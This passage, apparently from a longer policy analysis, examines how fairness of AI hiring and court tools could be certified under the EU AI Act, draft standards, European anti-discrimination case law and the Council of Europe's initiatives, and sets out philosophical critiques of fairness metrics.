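Many tools will not have to meet that deadline. The amended Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one copy was lawfully sold before then, further copies of the same type and model can be sold without extra requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could use an unchanged hiring tool for years without anyone writing a bias profile for it.

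Article 43 applies self-assessment to points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include education, credit and welfare as well as hiring. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment for an initial phase because existing certifiers have their experience in product safety, and the risks here are of a different kind. Under the rules on the European Commission's page, providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have applied the harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, and otherwise need a notified body. A hiring tool's provider assesses itself whether or not it follows prEN 18283. Following the standard gives it a presumption of compliance, but it may use its own method instead and defend that if an authority asks.

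The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. Providers can also avoid assessment from the start by declaring that a listed system is not high-risk. They must document their reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it.

Filling in the profile raises a privacy problem. To compare ethnic groups, the provider needs to know people's ethnic origin, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The amended Act allows providers to process it to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must control access to the ethnic data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Another condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. Read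 literally, this would stop an independent certifier from recalculating the gap from the provider's records. The certifier would have to trust the provider's figures or assemble a separate test set, perhaps from volunteers.

### Earlier documents on bias

Standards bodies had dealt with the choice of metric before, and had left it to the developer each time. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), known as TR 24027, is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. It describes ways of measuring bias at every stage of a system's life, from data collection to use. These include equalised odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity, but readers must work out which one suits their system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025), a draft national standard with identical content, shows that India is interested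 in this catalogue as well as in its own single score.

A later specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, covers how to treat bias in models that classify cases or predict quantities. It includes identifying the system's stakeholders and setting acceptance criteria, so the idea of deciding in advance what counts as good enough predates the European draft. CEN approved it provisionally in October 2024, initially for three years (CEN-CENELEC, *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024*, 2024). Davis and Schmidt find that the specification avoids directly addressing what bias is and how to mitigate it properly.

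IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias published in early 2025, comes closest to prEN 18283. It also uses the term "bias profile", for a record kept throughout a system's life. In it, an organisation sets out whom the system may affect, which biases the organisation considered and how it responded. IEEE 7003 is a process standard and sets no general limit on the gap between groups. The European draft would also be linked to the law through the presumption of compliance.

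### What the voluntary programmes certify

The Act requires no outside certificate for a hiring tool, so any certificate will come from a voluntary programme. Most of these programmes assess how an organisation manages bias, and few specify how large a gap is acceptable.

IEEE CertifAIEd assesses AI products and services against criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. The bias criteria concern systematic errors that create unfair outcomes, such as favouring one arbitrary group of users over another. The mark means that an assessor found adequate evidence of measures against such errors, not that the system met a numerical limit common to all certified products.

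ForHumanity, a non-profit that has also taken part in the European committee's meetings, writes audit criteria and leaves the audits to others. Auditors can answer each criterion only with yes or no. This should make two auditors more likely to agree, but it does not remove the need for judgement about fairness. For example, if a criterion requires the audited organisation to have documented its threshold, a yes confirms that the document exists, but the threshold may still be poor.

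The Responsible AI Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a scheme in which bias and fairness form one of several dimensions, which also include robustness, explainability and accountability. A buyer who cares mainly about discrimination would need the results for that dimension, because the overall certificate covers the others too. The scheme from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the Swiss certifier CertX is more technical. Its main headings are reliability, transparency, safety and security, and human oversight. Fairness is not among them, so a buyer would learn little from a certificate under this scheme about how a hiring tool treats different groups.

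Two countries have tried national marks. Malta's Digital Innovation Authority launched a certification programme for AI in 2019. In Denmark, business organisations and the consumer council introduced the D-seal in 2021, mainly for companies' IT security and responsible data use. Neither produced a fairness metric or threshold that other countries adopted.

ETUC reports that ISO and IEC are preparing guidance on designing certification schemes for AI. A scheme could build on prEN 18283 by requiring a bias profile, having an outsider challenge the reasons in it, and repeating the tests on fresh data. This would be much more informative than a general mark for ethical AI.

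### Who chooses, and who gets to see

It is unclear why a committee of technical experts should decide how much inequality between ethnic groups the public must accept. Davis and Schmidt argue that the AI Act outsources its difficult moral questions to bodies with mainly technical expertise. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions on their own, and they may never reach consensus if they seek it among parties with opposing interests. Any standard they produce could be too vague to guide anyone, or too rigid for the variety of systems and values it has to cover.

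A non-governmental organisation took a related complaint to the EU's Ombudsman in 2025. On opening the inquiry, the Ombudsman recorded its objections that the committee's members, the interests they represent and the minutes of its meetings were not public, and that big technology companies prevailed. In November 2026, she found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency.

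There is some evidence that the review can lead to real changes. When the Commission examined the committee's working draft on cybersecurity, it listed improvements the draft needed, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The committee is also more mixed than the complaint might suggest. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, and trade unions, consumer groups, small businesses and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, all had representatives there. During the public comment period, any interested party can respond through a national standards body without being a member. However, attending meetings does not guarantee influence, and campaign groups struggle to find the time and money for years of technical meetings.

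Even a well-run committee could be the wrong place to settle a moral question. Defenders of the draft reply that the committee does not settle it, because the draft fixes the steps and lets the provider choose the metric and the tolerance. But the provider has an even weaker claim to make that choice, since it is a company that wants its product to pass. The defence works only if somebody independent can reject a bad justification. For hiring tools, that means an authority that investigates the system later, a court, or a voluntary certifier that the provider pays. Davis and Schmidt concede that it is easier to criticise lawmakers for relying on standards bodies than to find a better solution within the Act's framework.

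Napolitano objects that the provider shares the bias profile only with the authorities, not with the people the system affects. EU law gives people certain rights to transparency and explanation when automated decisions affect them, but no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose and why, what biases it identified, or what it considers acceptable. A rejected applicant therefore cannot contest a badly chosen threshold, because she has never seen it.

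Discovery then depends on someone deciding to look. The campaign group Global Witness investigated Facebook's job advertisements in France. The platform showed ads for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and ads for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the ads did not target either sex. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equalities regulator found the system discriminatory in 2025. A CV filter at a medium-sized firm is unlikely to attract that kind of attention.

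Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision. It had argued that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an ad, much as a sports brand would advertise in a sports magazine and not a gardening one. That is a stated reason for choosing an objective, and it would fit in a bias profile. A certifier who checked only that the provider had given a reason would have passed the algorithms, but the regulator weighed the reason and found against Meta.

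Equality bodies may be able to do this weighing for more systems. Under the amended Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documentation they need for their work through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, which must request it from the provider if necessary. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025) is a guide to investigating with the Act's powers. Access to documentation answers part of Napolitano's objection, since a body that represents the people affected could read the profile. But the body first needs some reason to suspect a particular tool, and the applicants who might supply one still lack information about it.

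A voluntary scheme could make publication a condition of the certificate. A metric, a tolerance and a test result reveal very little about how a model scores a CV, which weakens any objection from providers that publication would expose trade secrets or help applicants game the tool. Legal risk is a more plausible reason for reluctance, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published impact ratio of 0.53 as evidence.

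## The case for human rights law as the standard

Legislators have already banned discrimination, and judges have applied the ban for decades, so a rejected applicant's lawyer could take that ratio to a European court without first having to settle what fairness means. On this view, certifiers should take their requirement from that body of law, so they would not need to invent a notion of fairness or borrow one from the company they are assessing.

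The argument is partly about legitimacy. Governments negotiated the human rights treaties and accepted them as binding, whereas the committee writing prEN 18283 is unelected. All 46 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, have ratified the European Convention on Human Rights, and individuals can take a state to the Convention's court in Strasbourg. More than 170 states worldwide have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also prohibits discrimination. No fairness metric has comparable support. Even prEN 18283 uses the EU's Charter as the starting point for its list of groups at risk.

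Another, more practical argument is that rights are set out in written articles that lawyers already know how to apply. For this reason, Quiniou (2020), in *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*, prefers "human rights by design" to the more common "ethics by design".

Treaties bind states, however, not software companies. The provider of a hiring tool is subject to human rights law mostly through national equality laws, many of which implement EU directives.

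### How European law tests for discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, for example if a tool deducts points from women. EU law permits this in very few circumstances, except when the characteristic is age. A tool that doesn't take sex or ethnic origin as an input is more likely to discriminate indirectly than directly.

A court deciding whether the hiring tool discriminates would start with the protected ground. EU employment law covers sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The European Convention on Human Rights has a longer list, which ends with "other status". If the tool marked down applicants who filled in the form at night, EU employment law would not help them unless a protected group was more likely to apply at night. Quiniou warns that profiling may produce new forms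 of discrimination that don't fit any familiar category.

The court then decides whom to compare, which might be everyone who applied or only those who met the advertised requirements. Among all 200 applicants, the tool recommends 45% of group A and 24% of group B. The court must decide whether this difference puts group B at a "particular disadvantage". If an applicant shows facts from which the court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the employer.

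The employer can still win by justifying the practice. The EU's Court of Justice set out the usual test in 1986, in a case about a German department store that kept many part-time workers, mostly women, out of its pension scheme. The practice must serve a real business need and be both suitable and necessary for meeting it.

Finding competent staff is a legitimate aim. Suitability depends on whether the tool identifies people who can do the job. The equal true positive rates support the employer's case on this point, if the records used to calculate them are reliable. Necessity depends on whether another tool, or a different cut-off, would find equally good staff with less harm to group B. If so, the employer will struggle to defend this one.

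A judge therefore does not have to choose between metrics that conflict on a certificate. The impact ratio is evidence of disadvantage, and the error rates are evidence about whether that disadvantage is justified.

The law also limits how a provider may repair a tool. One way to equalise error rates, which Hardt and colleagues described, is to give each group its own cut-off score. But rejecting an applicant from group A with a score that would have earned someone from group B an interview looks very much like direct discrimination. EU law allows positive action only within narrow limits, so a tool could satisfy equalised odds by unlawful means.

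The case law gives certifiers no general numerical threshold for disparity. In 1999, the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court thought the gap did not look large enough to suggest sex discrimination, but added that even a smaller one might be enough if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the law lords found the disparity considerable but accepted the government's justification for it. The British requirement would pass the four-fifths rule comfortably, with a ratio of 0.89. But if we compare the employees who lacked protection, the figures are 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, which made women 38% more likely to be unprotected.

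Some cases are much easier. In 2007, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the Czech Republic for placing Roma children in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. According to the applicants' figures for the city of Ostrava, 50.3% of Roma pupils attended these schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils. The court also held that people can prove indirect discrimination without statistics.

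Judges need this freedom because they see one set of facts at a time, usually after the harm has happened. A certifier has to decide in advance about a product that hundreds of employers may use. The provider will also reasonably want to know the pass mark before paying for the assessment.

### The findings against Facebook

The Dutch and French equality bodies applied the ban on indirect discrimination in their 2025 rulings on Facebook's job adverts. Global Witness had placed adverts for real jobs on the platform in 2022 and 2023. The countries tested were the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to the American broadcaster KVIA. Across these countries, men saw 90.9% of the adverts for typically male jobs and women saw 78.6% of those for typically female jobs, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination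 in its advertising model*. The French results for mechanics and preschool teachers were even more lopsided.

Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a statement from the complainants' lawyers, sets out the reasoning behind the ruling of 18 February 2025. Showing job adverts is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate in providing it. The Global Witness research was enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise them.

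France's Défenseur des Droits reached its decision on 10 October 2025, after a complaint from Global Witness and two women's organisations. It found that the job ads algorithm "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The regulator recommended changes within three months, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*.

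Neither finding rests on an agreed fairness metric. The investigators knew who had seen each advert but had no figures on who was qualified to be a mechanic, so they could not have calculated equalised odds for the jobs. The gap was so large that almost any comparison would have shown it. If equal numbers of French men and women could have seen the mechanic advert, women saw it at about 6% of the rate for men.

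A fairness metric could even have supported Meta's defence that it aims adverts at the people most interested in them. The company had given much the same answer to an earlier complaint by Global Witness in Britain. Suppose a certifier had tested how well the algorithm predicted who would click. If women clicked on mechanic adverts less often, an accurate system would show them fewer, and it could do well on equalised odds or calibration with clicks as the measure of success. But the algorithm learns from clicks, so a stereotype in past behaviour can determine who sees the next advert. MediaLaws reports that Meta acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping.

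Meta had also stopped advertisers from targeting job adverts by gender. The disparity arose anyway, because Facebook's own system chose the audience. A certifier who checked only the advertisers' settings would have found nothing wrong.

These cases give the legal approach limited support. Equality bodies, not courts, issued the findings, and the Dutch Institute's rulings are not legally binding. It is also hard to predict from a gap of more than ten to one what the same bodies would decide if a hiring tool recommended 45% of men and 39% of women.

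### A metric drawn from the case law

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell examined whether European case law contains a usable metric. They concluded that judges had often relied on intuition instead of statistics and had set no consistent threshold. But they found one good method of comparison in the British dismissal case, where the Court of Justice had recommended comparing the sexes both among the people who met the condition and among those who did not.

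They turned this into a measure called conditional demographic disparity. For the hiring tool, the basic disparity is group B's share of the rejected applicants minus its share of the recommended ones:

DD = (B's share of those rejected) − (B's share of those recommended)

A positive figure means the tool rejects a disproportionate number of people from B. The tool rejects 131 applicants, 76 of them from B (58%), and recommends 69, 24 of them from B (35%). The disparity is therefore 0.23.

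"Conditional" means repeating the calculation among people who share some characteristic that may legitimately affect the decision. Amazon built the measure into its software for detecting bias, and its version combines the results into an average weighted by the number of people nᵣ in each subgroup r, out of n in total:

CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵣ × DDᵣ

Suppose that half the applicants have a technical diploma, and that most of those who do are from group A.

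| | With diploma | Without diploma | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended from A | 42 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 45 of 100 |
| Recommended from B | 17 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 24 of 100 |
| B's share of those rejected | 32% | 70% | 58% |
| B's share of those recommended | 29% | 70% | 35% |
| Disparity | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

Once the calculation takes the diploma into account, the weighted average disparity is only about 0.01. If the job requires the diploma, this is useful evidence for the employer. If it does not, the tool is using the diploma to exclude people from B, and 0.23 is the figure that matters. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so someone has to decide whether the diploma is a legitimate condition, which is most of what a court decides when it considers justification. Meta could likewise have asked for its figures to take past clicks into account, and the argument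 would then have been about whether clicks are a legitimate reason for showing a job to one sex.

The measure also works poorly for small groups. A tool might recommend 500 of 1,000 applicants but none of the 20 who belong to an ethnic minority. The minority would then make up 4% of those rejected and 0% of those recommended, so the disparity would be only 0.04. A fixed limit of 0.05 would allow this total exclusion but fail many milder cases that involve larger groups.

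Wachter and colleagues wanted companies, claimants and regulators to start from the same statistical evidence, but they proposed no such limit and left the verdict to judges. Judges have used the facts of each case to decide who belongs in the comparison, how large a disadvantage has to be and what can excuse it. Wachter and colleagues valued much of this flexibility because it lets the law respond to new practices and changing social attitudes. A threshold in software would fix one answer chosen by a programmer.

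A certifier could accept all this and still require every provider to publish its conditional demographic disparity, the conditions it used, and its reasons for choosing them. Providers would then report the same calculation, which prEN 18283 does not ensure, but the certificate still could not guarantee that the tool was lawful.

### A plan to certify AI used in courts

The Council of Europe's judicial efficiency commission (CEPEJ) made the most developed attempt to base AI certification on human rights. In 2018, it adopted an Ethical Charter for AI used in and around the courts, such as search engines for case law, tools that predict lawsuit outcomes, and systems that help judges set damages or sentences. Two years later, it adopted a feasibility study by Matthieu Quiniou, a Paris barrister and university lecturer, on certifying such tools.

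The Charter has five principles:

- respect for fundamental rights
- non-discrimination
- quality and security of data
- transparency, impartiality and fairness
- user control, so that the people who use a system can make their own informed choices

Quiniou had to turn these into indicators that an assessor could verify. For non-discrimination, a provider would remove information that could reveal sensitive traits, including a party's home address, income and family situation. The certifier would inspect the datasets to confirm this and run paired tests, submitting the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the surname or address, and comparing the results. Users could fill in a form to request the removal of other revealing data.

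Paired tests are easy to understand and can catch crude discrimination. If a tool suggests lower damages when only the surname changes from French to Arabic, a judge can see the problem without a formula. But deleting data partly undermines these tests, because once a provider has removed addresses, changing the address cannot change the result and the tool passes automatically. The tests also reveal little about indirect discrimination. A hiring tool might give the same answer after every change of surname and still select two groups at very different rates, because of differences in schooling or work history that the test does not change.

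Quiniou acknowledges that removing sensitive data can itself create bias. A defendant's health condition, for example, may reduce their responsibility for an offence, and a tool without that information might recommend too harsh a sentence.

A larger gap in the study's plan is that removal and paired testing apply only to systems outside a public authority's control. Systems under such control would instead need an AI officer, a role modelled on the data protection officer, and an impact assessment that explains the safeguards. A justice ministry could therefore meet the non-discrimination criteria for its own sentencing tool by appointing the officer and writing the assessment, without anyone comparing the tool's results for different defendants.

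The study covers fairness in a single sentence, noting that it overlaps with non-discrimination and referring back to that principle. The appendix lists every criterion with its method of assessment, but it has no separate row for fairness and no metric or pass mark for discrimination. One criterion is simply "No human rights violation", and the evidence for it is a report explaining how the designers took rights into account.

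Compliance with human rights law is hard to audit. At a webinar summarised in the Council of Europe's *AI&Law Breakfasts*, the Geneva lawyer Yaniv Benamou argued that auditors need criteria that allow a yes or no answer as far as possible, or that refer to recognised norms. Human rights law supplies recognised norms, but two competent lawyers can read the same report and disagree about whether a tool violates them.

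Quiniou considered several options for who should certify AI systems. Providers could assess themselves, which he thought would encourage vigilance but would not be enough for systems used in courts. CEPEJ or an institute linked to the Council of Europe could certify systems directly, with more legitimacy and closer control over lobbying, but at a higher running cost. Approved private bodies would be quicker and cheaper. Software could monitor certified systems continuously, but it still had to be developed. Quiniou also described a combination in which providers make the initial assessment, approved bodies check technical matters such as security, and CEPEJ concentrates on human rights and discrimination.

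The model for direct certification was the European Pharmacopoeia, which the Council of Europe's members created by treaty in 1964. It sets legally binding quality requirements for medicines and their ingredients, which manufacturers must meet before they can sell a medicine in any of its 39 member states. A Council of Europe directorate with about 400 staff runs it, which shows that a human rights organisation can operate a demanding technical scheme for decades. However, a pharmacopoeia specifies how to test a substance and how much of an impurity to allow, and CEPEJ's plan had no comparable test or limit for discrimination.

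### From a label to a questionnaire

CEPEJ never introduced the label. In June 2021, its members saw a plan for introducing it but postponed the decision after talks with the European Commission, which had just proposed the AI Act. In December, CEPEJ (2021) recommended other measures "instead of further pursuing a fully-fledged labelling initiative". It expected the AI Act to make certification procedures compulsory for high-risk AI, including AI in courts, and the Council of Europe was preparing a treaty on AI. CEPEJ therefore doubted that a separate label would add much or last.

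The AI Act also does not require the expected outside certification for AI that helps judges research facts or apply the law. These systems come under point 8 of Annex III, and their providers carry out the assessment themselves. Quiniou had rejected self-assessment alone as insufficient for these systems.

Instead of the label, CEPEJ developed a form with 29 questions, the *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023, revised June 2025). The people who buy or develop software for the courts, such as IT and project managers, fill it in themselves, or they can ask an outside supplier to do so when it bids for a contract. CEPEJ recommends that a supervisory group then discuss the answers.

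In Question 13, on discrimination, managers report whether anyone has audited the data, the model or the results for bias, and if so, who did it and by what method, such as paired testing. Managers who report a bias must say whether it could lead to discrimination, on which grounds, and what caused it. If they cannot identify the cause, or have done nothing about the risk, the form advises them to reconsider deploying the system. The form does not define how large a difference counts as a bias, so managers decide that themselves.

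The four questions under transparency, impartiality and fairness concern whether outsiders can audit the source code and training data, whether the model's criteria are understandable, and whether the records are in plain language. A transparent tool could fully satisfy all four and still treat ethnic groups very differently.

For systems used in decisions about imprisonment, the form goes further than most technical standards by including a question about whether the AI encourages release and alternative measures over incarceration. The question reflects a judgement, based on the value human rights law places on liberty, that wrongful detention is worse than wrongful release. This would help an engineer choose between a tool's false positives and false negatives more than a general instruction to be fair, but it does not specify how many wrongful detentions are too many.

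Four judicial institutions began testing the form in September 2024, including the French Cour de Cassation and courts in Italy, Spain and Estonia. According to CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most of the projects were low-risk and transcribed hearings, removed names from judgments or sorted cases. CEPEJ designed the form mainly for high-risk systems, so this trial could not show whether managers would spot discrimination in a tool that recommends sentences, or stop using the tool if they did.

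The 2021 decision did allow a system's owner to receive a label, a mark of conformity with the Charter, after applying the assessment tool thoroughly and publishing the documentation. Publication would let outsiders challenge the answers, which they cannot do while a completed form stays inside the court that filled it in.

### The AI convention and a public interest mark

CEPEJ was waiting for the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and then binds only the parties that have ratified it. Those parties must respect equality and non-discrimination throughout an AI system's life and have measures for assessing and reducing risks to human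 rights. These duties cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party may choose a different way of dealing with the risks.

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a method to help with these assessments. Assessors first look at the system's purpose and setting to decide how thorough the assessment should be. They consult people the system may affect, then rate each possible harm by how serious, widespread, reversible and likely it is. Finally, they plan how to prevent or reduce the harms. HUDERIA is voluntary, and other methods can satisfy the convention.

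Under HUDERIA, assessors of the hiring tool would consult people from group B, who might point out that past managers had marked them down. But the method has no formula for rating the gap in selection rates, so one assessor might call it a moderate harm and another a serious one. CEPEJ's advisory board describes its 29 questions as a starting point towards a full impact assessment of this kind for the courts.

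*A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024), from the Forum on Information and Democracy, proposes a mark that consumers would recognise, modelled on Fairtrade. The Forum is an international body that grew out of an agreement among states on media and democracy. A non-profit organisation, with half its representation from the Global South, would set the scheme's criteria, drawing on international principles. A provider would assess itself, and then an accredited independent certifier would assess it and give a pass or fail.

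Human rights come first among the proposal's criteria for companies, but the minimum requirement is a public commitment to respect them and a due diligence process. The Forum concedes that a company may not keep its commitment, and that checking compliance in depth would be complex. Under fairness, the proposal mainly covers whether a company respected the rights of the writers and artists whose work trained its model. To address discrimination, the Forum separately asks providers to publish impact assessments before deployment and review them regularly.

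The mark would cover systems that the public uses directly, mainly large language models. It would not cover an employer's hiring tool. On a chatbot's label, "fair" could mean that the company had paid its sources, but a user who had been reading about discrimination law might think it meant that the chatbot treats women and men alike.

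## The case that fairness cannot be measured

"Fair" can refer to writers' fees on one label and to sex discrimination on another, so the word may not name anything a certifier can measure. Critics who draw that conclusion often fail to separate three claims. The mildest is that no metric captures everything fairness involves. A much stronger claim is that a perfectly fair system can fail nearly every metric, so passing them is not even a minimum requirement. The third is that a good result may lend authority to a practice that nobody should have approved. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and each would leave a certifier with something different to certify.

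### No metric captures all of fairness

Social scientists often study constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. They infer these from things they can observe, such as income. The inference depends on assumptions and can go wrong. A wealthy artist who earns little, for example, will rank too low if income is the only measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many harms from computer systems arise because developers confuse a construct with the measure they chose for it.

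Fairness is a construct too. The argument that no formula can capture it rests on two further premises: fairness is "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict, and a formula can express only a few of them. For example, the philosopher Richard Arneson describes four conceptions of equal opportunity, and Jacobs and Wallach think that metrics comparing groups could express at most one or two.

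Jacobs and Wallach argue that a measure should be reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. One model that rated New York teachers by their pupils' test scores gave an experienced teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. A measure should also be valid, meaning that it measures what its users believe it measures. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity, which a certifier could turn into questions about a fairness metric.

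| Kind of validity | Question about a fairness metric |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content | Does the metric cover everything that belongs to fairness, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of fairness that are known to be valid? |
| Discriminant | Does it partly track something other than fairness? |
| Predictive | Does it predict things that should go with fairness, such as fewer justified complaints? |
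| Hypothesis | Do the results support what researchers already have good reason to believe about fairness? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when institutions act on the results? |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a certifier cannot simply tick seven boxes.

The case starts with content validity. If equalised odds is the metric for the hiring tool, it covers the tool's mistakes about the 200 people who applied, but not whether people in group B ever saw the job advert, whether a rejected applicant can get an error corrected, or why the tool rejected anyone. No metric of outcomes can fully supply the reasons. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an example from employment law. An employer who dismisses a worker because of her race breaks the law, and one who dismisses her for a legitimate reason does not, but a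 table of outcomes records one dismissal either way. A pattern might emerge over hundreds of dismissals, but the table still would not contain the reason for any of them.

The hiring tool also does badly on convergent validity, which requires measures of the same thing to agree. Its gap on equalised odds is zero, a perfect result, yet its impact ratio is 0.53 and its predictive values differ by 22 percentage points. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the metrics measure different things under one name, so their disagreement does not mean that one of them is faulty. Equalised odds expresses the idea that each group should bear comparable errors, and predictive parity the idea that a recommendation should mean the same for everyone. Choosing between them is a value judgement, but the people the tool assesses may never notice this because the choice looks like mathematics.

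Agreement between metrics would also be weak evidence that they measure fairness. Two metrics can agree closely and share an error if both are based on past managers' ratings of who is "qualified".

Fairness is also hard to measure in language models. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) points to benchmarks where different metrics for the same bias give contradictory results, and to models whose answers change with the wording of the prompt. A certifier who used one language model to grade another's answers would need to validate the grader as well. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines such graders using Jacobs and Wallach's framework.

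This argument is hard to fault, but its conclusion is modest. Jacobs and Wallach ask people who measure fairness to state which understanding of it they mean, but do not tell anyone to stop measuring contested things. Economists, for example, disagree about what poverty is but still publish poverty rates, as long as they state where they drew the line.

The Know-Center, an Austrian research centre, reaches the same conclusion in a white paper where it first asks whether certifying fairness is "Mission Impossible?". Because ideas of fairness conflict, vary between countries and change over time, the Know-Center thinks a certifier should report that an application is "fair in the following sense", never simply that it is fair. The certifier should also describe that sense so that users can follow it.

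The developer settles the definition of fairness before anyone tests the application, as in the European draft on bias. The Know-Center also wants the developer to consider how fair the status quo is without the application. For example, a tool with an impact ratio of 0.53 might replace recruiters whose ratio was 0.40. The certifier then reviews the definition for gaps, recalculates the metrics, examines the whole application and writes a report for the public.

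Even if no metric captures all of fairness, a certificate for the hiring tool could still state that the tool recommended 80% of qualified applicants in each group, who counted as qualified, and how many people the test included. It could not call the tool fair without those details. A marketing department is more likely to drop them than any other part of the certificate, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that buyers may adopt a system labeled "fair" without assessing it critically.

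### No metric is necessary for fairness

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that equal error rates are not even a minimum requirement for fairness. A certifier who used them as one would treat unequal rates as proof that a tool is unfair, while accepting that a tool with equal rates might be unfair too.

Hedden imagines giving each person a weighted coin at random and randomly assigning them to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. In the table, the share of coins with each label that land heads exactly matches the chance on that label.

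| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 = 90% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Correct among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
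| Wrong predictions overall | 4 of 20 = 20% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

The method fails ten of the eleven metrics Hedden considers, including demographic parity, equalised odds, predictive parity and equal accuracy. The theorems about conflicting metrics cannot explain this, because they apply when base rates differ, and here the base rates are equal.

The argument has three premises. If a metric is necessary for fairness, every fair method of prediction satisfies it. The coin method is fair, since it uses only the relevant fact about each person, applies the same cut-off to everyone and ignores which room they are in. The coin method fails ten metrics, so none of the ten is necessary for fairness. The arithmetic is right and the reasoning is valid, so a critic has to deny that the method is fair or explain why an example with coins is a poor guide to predictions about people.

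The gaps arise because room A contains clear cases and room B contains close calls. Nobody can predict a nearly balanced coin as well as a heavily weighted one. A hiring tool could show similar gaps if many applicants from one group were borderline candidates, even if it treated every borderline candidate alike.

Hedden's example does not rule out calibration within groups. In each room, three quarters of the people with a score of 0.75 have coins that land heads. Hedden thinks calibration may be necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups, but doubts that it is sufficient.

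A certifier who required only calibration within each group would offer very little protection. Suppose a tool scored applicants from group A individually but gave all 100 applicants from group B a score of 0.2, the share of them who were qualified. The tool could be perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all 20 qualified applicants from B. Hedden could object that this tool uses group membership directly, but a developer might get much the same result by using postcodes instead.

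Calibration can also require using group membership. In a variant of the example, the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. Calibrated scores then have to depend on which room a person is in. A hiring tool that did the equivalent would score people by their ethnic origin, which EU law would very likely treat as direct discrimination. Hedden would sooner give up the rule against using group membership than calibration, but a European employer does not have that option.

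Critics have replied that people are not coins, which is also the title of one response, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads. An applicant has no such label, so a hiring tool estimates their chance of doing the job well from the records of similar people. Developers decide which similarities count, and the records may describe some groups badly. A metric could therefore be necessary for fair predictions of this kind even though it is unnecessary for coins.

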